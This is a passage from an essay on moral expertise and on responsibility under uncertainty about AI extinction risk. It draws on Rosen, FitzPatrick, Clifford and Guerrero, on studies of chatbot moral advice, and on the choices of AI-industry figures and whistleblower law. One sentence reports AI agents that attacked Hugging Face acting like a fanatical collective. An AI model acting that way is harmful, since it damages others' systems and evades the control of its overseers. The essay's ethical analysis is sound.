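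These results count against adopting a philosopher's quick verdict on an unfamiliar case, but they don't rule out that philosophers are better at other things. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite research in which philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments and evidence much better than comparison groups did. Order also had less effect when philosophers considered a general principle. About 60% agreed that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect, whichever puzzle they had seen first, although the same researchers had found a difference of 16 points in an earlier experiment.

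Wording and order affected ordinary people's verdicts just as much, so the results give them no reason to trust their own verdicts more. An official who hears that an AI system has a 95% chance of leaving everyone alive may be more willing to approve it than one who hears that it has a 5% chance of killing everyone. A board could guard against this by reading both descriptions before it votes, and by asking philosophers for arguments that its members can examine rather than for verdicts.

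### People who prefer a chatbot's moral advice

Some researchers have looked for moral expertise in AI systems. The psychologist Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared moral advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column *The Ethicist*. According to *Scientific American*, 900 people recruited online rated the model's advice "more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct" than Appiah's.

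Most of those raters were not specialists, and specialists might notice flaws that others miss. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) therefore included a panel of academics and clergy. They used 20 dilemmas from the same column and gave the older GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate. Participants who did not know who had written each piece of advice preferred the model's 57% of the time. The panel preferred it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of its members made this comparison, so the result is consistent with no preference.

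People also cared about the source of the advice. In a larger experiment, participants who had not yet seen any advice wanted it from an AI in only 27% of cases. Among those who read both answers, 47% of choices favoured the AI's when the sources were labelled and 54% when they were not. Part of the rise from 27% to 47% may have come from asking whose advice was more useful instead of whose people would want.

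These ratings don't show that the model's advice was right. The researchers had no correct answers to check it against, so they could measure only what readers thought of it, and as Meincke and colleagues acknowledge, readers judged its content and its writing together. Goldman gave little weight to polish in human experts, and language models are extremely good at it. Readers may also have rated the model highly because they already agreed with it, which is McGrath's problem again. The column's dilemmas include infidelity and whether to move someone's unattended beach gear, so doing well on them is weak evidence of an ability to judge a risk to all of humanity.

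Other experiments have found faults that readers of a single answer would miss. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave models and people the same dilemmas. When rules conflicted with consequences, the models recommended doing nothing more often than people did. Most of them, though not GPT-4o, also tended to answer "no" however the question was phrased. Such a model might tell an engineer not to take a job, but also tell her not to turn it down if she asked that instead. In PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, Maximilian Maier said that high ratings do "not mean that their advice is actually more sound".

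Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that changing the labels of two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter models' answers. This resembles the effect of wording on philosophers. Newer models may be more consistent.

A model can be useful to someone who does not defer to it. The engineer could ask for the best arguments against taking the job, check the facts, and decide whether the arguments persuade her. This is what Hills means by taking advice, and it works even if the model is a poor judge of right and wrong. If she wants a verdict instead, she should at least ask the question several ways and see whether the answer stays the same.

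## What people are responsible for when no one can tell them the answer

An engineer may study the evidence, question the experts, seek moral advice, and still not know whether to accept a job at an AI company. If she accepts and the company's system does terrible harm, she might say that nobody could have told her it would. Some people would accept this as an excuse, while others would say the uncertainty gave her more reason to be careful.

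People may be using "responsible" in different senses. Someone is responsible for a past harm if they deserve blame for it, and for a present danger if they have a duty to do something about it. Ignorance might remove the blame without removing the duty.

### How ignorance might excuse almost everyone

The philosophers Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen argue that ignorance excuses far more than most people think. Zimmerman published the argument in *Moral Responsibility and Ignorance* (1997), and Rosen developed it in *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003) and *Skepticism about Moral Responsibility* (2004). It runs roughly as follows:

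1. People who do wrong without knowing that it is wrong are to blame only if they are to blame for not knowing.
2. Nobody controls directly what they know. People are therefore to blame for not knowing only if their ignorance came from something they did or failed to do earlier, and they are to blame for that.
3. If they did not know that the earlier act or omission was wrong, step 1 applies to it as well, and they must have been at fault even earlier.
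4. This cannot go back for ever. So people are to blame for what they do in ignorance only if it goes back to something they did while knowing it was wrong.

Suppose the head of an AI company releases a dangerous system she thought was safe. She had not paid outsiders to test it because she thought her own staff's tests were enough. She thought so because she had stopped reading the company's critics two years earlier, sincerely believing they were cranks. She never did anything she knew was wrong, so on this argument she is not to blame.

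The argument covers ignorance of right and wrong as well as ignorance of facts. Rosen describes a lord in the ancient Hittite empire who buys and sells slaves. The lord knows how he treats them, but everyone around him takes slavery for granted and he has never suspected that it is wrong. Rosen thinks that the lord acts wrongly but that blaming him would be unfair. It is also very hard to tell whether someone acted against their own judgement or had talked themselves into thinking the act was fine. Rosen concludes that people can hardly ever be confident that anyone deserves blame.

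Strangely, this gives the best excuse to people who never doubt themselves. It also doesn't help the engineer decide. If she thinks, "I don't know whether this is wrong, so nobody can blame me", she has already noticed her ignorance and can do something about it.

### Ignorance that people could have avoided

William FitzPatrick, in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance* (2008), argues that people can be to blame for an act even if neither it nor anything that led to it was knowingly wrong. His example is Mr Potter, the ruthless banker in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, who sincerely thinks his business methods are proper. Potter is intelligent and lives among people who treat one another decently, so he has had every chance to learn better, but he arrogantly dismisses anyone who disagrees with him. FitzPatrick thinks ignorance is blameworthy if someone could reasonably have been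 expected to correct it, given their abilities and opportunities, but failed to do so through vices such as arrogance, laziness or lack of curiosity.

On this account, the head of the AI company is probably to blame, because she could have read her critics' work and chose not to. The Hittite lord may not be to blame, since nobody he knew could have shown him his mistake.

Levy, who doubts that novices can identify experts, argued in a 2009 reply to FitzPatrick that people can reasonably be expected to question a belief only if they can see a reason to. An arrogant man doesn't see one, so it is unfair to demand that he look. This is plausible for someone whose upbringing closed his mind completely. But most people's arrogance is less thorough, and they notice a good objection for a moment before they brush it aside.

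People at AI companies are often reminded of the risks. In an interview reported in ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026), Coxon said that staff don't have time to think about the risks constantly, but that conversations about them come up around twice a week. Someone who hears about a danger that often can't easily claim they were unaware of it.

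Some people in the industry may also have done wrong knowingly. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes Amodei in its headline as saying that "for too long the industry lied" about AI's risks. Anyone who lied about the risks knew that what they said was false, so ignorance could not excuse them. But Amodei is accusing an industry that includes his competitors, and the charge fits some people in it much better than others.

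### The shipowner who stopped asking

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the mathematician W. K. Clifford describes a shipowner who makes himself ignorant. The shipowner is about to send emigrants to sea in a ship that he knows is old and has often needed repairs, and he wonders whether he should have it overhauled at great expense. He reminds himself that it has come home safely from many voyages, trusts in Providence, and stops suspecting the builders. By the time the ship sails, he sincerely believes it is sound. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

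Clifford holds the shipowner guilty of the passengers' deaths. The owner sincerely believed the ship was safe, but he had "no right to believe" it on the evidence he had, because he reached that belief by stifling his doubts. Clifford adds that the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, since whether he had a right to his belief depends on how he reached it. On this view, a company that released a powerful system after ignoring its own doubts would be at fault even if nobody was harmed.

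Zimmerman and Rosen could agree with Clifford's verdict if the shipowner knew he was doing wrong when he pushed his doubts aside. They would not blame a different shipowner, who never felt a doubt and whose father had taught him that only cowards have ships inspected. FitzPatrick could still blame him if he sneered at other owners in the port for having their ships inspected.

Clifford's general rule is that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. William James objected in *The Will to Believe* (1896) that people sometimes face an important choice they can't put off and the evidence can't settle. Refusing to believe either side then has consequences too. This is a fair objection, but Clifford also separates belief from action. He says that even a shipowner who is certain his ship is sound may feel obliged to have it examined before he trusts other people's lives to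 it.

The strength of that obligation depends on what an inspection could reveal. Suppose the ship carries 300 people, there is a 5% chance that she is unsound and will sink, and an inspector would find the fault 80% of the time. Inspecting her would save 300 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 12 lives on average. If inspectors knew so little about ships that they would find the fault only 1% of the time, the average would fall to 0.15. Extinction by AI is closer to the second case, because tests of present systems reveal little about much more capable ones. If nobody knows how to inspect a ship, her owner has to keep her in port or find passengers who know the danger and accept it, because paying for an inspection wouldn't meet his obligation.

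### Knowing that one does not know

Alexander Guerrero's *Don't Know, Don't Kill* (2007) is about people who are aware of their own ignorance. Suppose someone knows that she does not know whether an animal's life matters morally in the way a person's does. Guerrero argues that she is to blame if she kills it, unless she believes that something of substantial moral importance compels her to. A pleasant dinner is not important enough. Her ignorance does not excuse her, because she knows about it and could leave the animal alone. Guerrero also thinks that people have to inquire more carefully when more is at stake.

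This closes a gap in the regress argument. Rosen's lord believed that slavery was permissible. Someone who has no idea whether an act is permissible also doesn't know that it is wrong, but has much less of an excuse.

Many people who build AI are aware of their ignorance in this way. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes Hubinger as saying that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Someone who says this cannot later offer the excuse that he thought the problem was solved.

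Guerrero's principle applies when someone doesn't know whether a creature matters morally. AI developers know that people matter, but not whether their work will kill anyone. Extending the principle to them requires a threshold below which a chance of death doesn't count, because every driver knows that the next journey might kill someone. The principle also makes an exception when something important compels the act. Developers who think AI will cure most diseases, or that a dictatorship will build it if they don't, believe they have such a reason. But the principle requires them to actually have one, and their critics dispute whether they do.

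### "I followed the experts"

Relying on expert advice may seem a better excuse than relying on one's own guess. Clifford allows people to believe what someone tells them if they have reasonable grounds for thinking that the speaker knows the subject and is telling the truth. But he says that a busy man who claims to have no time to study a question should have no time to believe an answer to it.

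Suppose an official has to decide whether to license an AI system. Before hearing any opinions, she chooses three evaluators who work separately and have no financial ties to the company. She gives them all the company's test results and asks each what would change their mind. Two of them call the system safe enough to release in stages, and the third dissents. She reads the dissenting report, then licenses the system for release in stages, and it causes a disaster that none of them had foreseen.

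A second official wants to license a similar system because the company will create jobs in his district. The first evaluator he asks calls the system dangerous, so he keeps asking others until the fifth calls it safe. He puts that report on file and licenses the system, which also causes a disaster.

Both officials can truthfully say that they followed an expert, but a "safe" verdict is weaker evidence when someone keeps asking until they get one. Suppose an evaluator wrongly calls a dangerous system safe 20% of the time, correctly calls a safe one safe 80% of the time, and errs independently of other evaluators. If an official chooses one evaluator in advance, a "safe" verdict multiplies the odds that the system is safe by 0.8/0.2, or four. Someone who asks up to five evaluators, stopping at the first "safe", will get that verdict for 67% of dangerous systems (1 − 0.8⁵) and almost all safe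 ones, so it multiplies the odds by only about 1.5. The most favourable of several opinions is a poor guide for the same reason as the most optimistic of several actors in the unilateralist's curse. The second official also knew about the four unfavourable reports, which counted heavily against the system.

The first official has a good excuse, because the disaster shows a limit of the available knowledge, not a fault in how she used it. The second official is closer to Clifford's shipowner, and his expert's sincerity does not excuse him. American courts draw a similar line when defendants say they relied on a lawyer's advice. The defence generally works only if they told the lawyer all the relevant facts, sought the advice in good faith and followed it.

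Real cases often fall between these two. A new employee who trusts her company's safety team has chosen well-informed advisers, but trusting them is also convenient for her. She could test her motives by asking whether she would have looked for a second opinion if the team had told her to turn the job down.

People who rely on expert advice are excused only for the part of a decision the expert advised on. An official who accepts a 2% chance of catastrophe on everyone's behalf is still responsible for judging that 2% is acceptable, even if the figure came from the best evaluators. Enoch argues that people may sometimes defer on moral questions, but to defer on this one she would need to have asked someone with good moral judgement.

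### When many people contribute

An official or an executive seldom makes such a decision alone. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials: The Problem of Many Hands* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that because so many people contribute to what a government does, it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result.

Thompson prefers to judge each person separately rather than blame whoever is at the top or the whole organisation. The person at the top may have known little and had little control, while blaming the whole organisation can treat the clerk who objected in the same way as the minister who gave the order. Thompson asks whether each person's actions or failures to act contributed to the outcome, and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. More than one person can be fully responsible for the same harm, so finding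 one person responsible does not clear the others.

Dividing work among many people can also leave all of them unaware of a danger. One team in an AI company may train a system, another test it and a third decide to release it. The testers may assume that somebody else is checking for a danger outside their instructions, and the third team may see only a summary that does not mention it. Everyone could then truthfully say they did not know about it. On FitzPatrick's account, they might still be to blame if they could easily have asked one another.

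Applied to AI, Thompson's approach gives different people different duties:

| | What they know | What they control | What they can refuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researcher at an AI company | How its systems behave, including unpublished results | Their own work and what they report to others | A task or the job, at a cost to themselves |
| Official who regulates AI | What companies disclose and advisers explain | Rules that bind every company in the country | A licence, if the law allows it |
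| Citizen | What other people publish | A vote, some money and some time | To use AI, though not to be exposed to its dangers |

Researchers often know most, so their strongest duty is to make sure bad news reaches someone who can act on it. Few can stop a company, and those who can't are not to blame merely because it went ahead. Officials know less, but they can make companies hold back when those companies don't trust one another to do so. An official who says "I am not an expert" has a duty to find good advisers, because doing nothing leaves the decision with the companies. Citizens have the least knowledge and control, and they can't reasonably be expected to study machine learning. They can still be expected to pay some attention when they vote and not to spread confident claims they have never checked.

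People can also move between these positions. Andy Matuschak, who designs software to help people think and learn, describes such a move in his notes *What is my personal moral responsibility with respect to AI risk?* (2023). He had read about AI risk for years but thought of it as "someone else's problem", much like nuclear non-proliferation. Then language models became good enough to give him ideas for systems he could build with them. He realised that building such systems, or even talking about them publicly, might make the danger worse, and that if he decided this was wrong, he might more or less have to give up his career.

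Matuschak usually favoured new technology and wanted to see machines with broadly human abilities in his lifetime. He was worried because AI models were improving faster than people could learn to deal with the harm they might do. He had not reached a conclusion and thought he might decide he was free to do what he liked. The problem was his mainly because he had gained some influence over it, though only a little, since one designer's prototypes have little effect on what AI companies build. He might therefore reasonably have a duty to avoid designs that encourage people to give AI systems dangerous powers, but not to give up the subject.

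### Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei

The problem of many hands can tempt people to say that their own part makes no difference. When Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, he addressed this excuse in posts on X, asking other researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken in how much was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic did understand this, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to build the technology themselves.

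Coxon's work was probably replaceable. If a company has 1,000 equally productive researchers and takes a month to replace one who resigns, it loses a thousandth of a month's work, or about 43 minutes. His warning had far more effect than the loss of his labour. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), it reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. In the personal blog post *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) argues that the warning spread because senior people still working at AI companies confirmed it.

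Others doubted that Coxon knew enough to judge. He had trained models and did not work on safety, and according to paddo he had joined Anthropic from OpenAI only in July. In *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*, Osterhout (2026) quotes the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who was surprised that Coxon had reached such a definitive conclusion "after six weeks on the job". This is a good reason not to adopt his forecasts. It counts for less against his moral claim that such a gamble "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", which someone could reasonably make without having worked at Anthropic.

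Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed. He said Anthropic was trying its best but was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem. Stanciuc calls this a trap, because everyone involved seems to think both that the risk is real and that stopping alone would leave the technology to whoever worries least. A researcher in Hubinger's position can also argue that an AI company without safety researchers would be more dangerous. These arguments defend staying as the right choice, rather than excusing it on the grounds that he didn't know. If they are wrong, he is mistaken about what his presence achieves. By stating his doubts publicly, he has at least met part of a researcher's duty, since other people can now act on them.

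According to paddo, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. The day before, he had called for the industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down: AI had been improving much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a fanatical collective. Amodei thinks that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, but that building it too fast would be reckless. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, and asked for agreements on pace, first among companies in democracies and then between countries.

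Paddo's complaint that Amodei accepted Coxon's diagnosis and prescribed the opposite is too harsh. Amodei rejected a halt, whereas Coxon had said a temporary ban on improving AI might be necessary. But Coxon told ABC News that the essay was "a substantial step" towards what he wanted.

Amodei returned to the subject in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which describes the "haunting question" of whether to work in AI at all. He answers that the risk depends on how people build and govern the technology. He thinks a careful company can lead others to copy its safety practices by competing with them for staff and customers. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

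If Amodei is right that the risk depends on builders' choices, builders are more responsible for it, because they can't treat a disaster as bad luck. He also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That promise would be more credible if the company said in advance what evidence would convince it. Like Clifford's shipowner, its leaders have money at stake when they weigh their doubts. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed to slow down, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Embedded evaluators are a partial answer, because they are outsiders who can inspect the company's work. In the role Amodei describes, they verify, report and help to assess, but they cannot stop the company from going ahead.

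### Joining a company that one fears

In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote about AI risk at Open Philanthropy, announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its model, Claude. He took the job even though he believed, as he wrote in the same announcement, that technology like Anthropic's had a significant probability of "destroying the entire future of the human species". He also thought that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk, and that nobody had an adequate plan for avoiding it.

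Elmore, who campaigns for a halt to AI development, replied "Sellout" and called his explanation "grade A cope", meaning a rationalisation to make himself feel better.

Carlsmith could not use ignorance as an excuse, because he stated the danger as plainly as his critics do. He needed a justification, a reason to think that joining Anthropic was not wrong. He could argue that the company would build Claude whether or not he joined, and that how Claude turns out may depend on who works on its character. If everyone who fears AI refuses to work on it, only people who don't fear it will work on it. He could still support laws to restrain the whole industry, including his employer.

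Someone who shares Elmore's view can answer that every thoughtful recruit makes a dangerous company more capable and more respectable. Politicians may conclude that the project can't be so bad if people who fear it are willing to join. An employee with a large salary and friends at the office also has reasons to keep believing the work is worthwhile. Arendt described how officials who stayed to prevent something worse accepted one measure after another. The objection doesn't have to depend on consequences. Ruth, who voted against the AI system because nobody had consented to the risk, would probably refuse to help impose it even if her refusal changed nothing.

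If only consequences mattered, the dispute would be about a very small change in the chance of extinction. Suppose Carlsmith's work lowers that chance by one in a million, which would save 8,000 lives on average. If his presence instead speeds up the race and raises the chance by the same amount, 8,000 more people would die on average. Nobody can measure so small an effect, or even tell whether it raises or lowers the risk, so neither he nor Elmore can prove the other wrong. His salary is a reason for him to examine his own side of the argument more strictly.

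People who join despite such doubts can reduce the risk of fooling themselves by writing down beforehand what would make them leave, such as the company breaking a safety commitment, and giving the list to a friend who doesn't work there. They can also refuse contracts that would stop them from criticising the company after they leave.

### Legal protection for people who speak up

How much anyone can demand of a researcher depends partly on what the researcher stands to lose by speaking up. Amodei lists laws in California, New York and Illinois that require AI developers to be more open about risks. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and also protects whistleblowers. Developers of the most advanced models may not punish certain employees for reporting a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that arises from a catastrophic risk,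 and they may not use contracts to prevent such reports. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The largest developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company, and tell them each month what the company has done in response.

The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents, and only if they report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. SB 53 would probably not have protected Coxon if he had kept his job and posted the same warning, because he worked on training models and addressed the public. California's general whistleblower law covers employees in any role, but mainly when they report something they reasonably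 believe to be illegal, and building a dangerous AI system may be legal.

New York and Illinois have broader general laws, which can protect employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if nobody has broken a law. Federal law protects people who tell the Securities and Exchange Commission about possible fraud, so an employee could report a company that had misled investors about its safety tests. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to protect AI employees nationwide who report security flaws or dangers to the public.

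The European Union's general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. They can protect someone who goes to the press if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report, or if the person reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. But the report must concern a breach of the law, so an employee who thinks a lawful project is too dangerous may still have to choose between keeping their job and speaking out.
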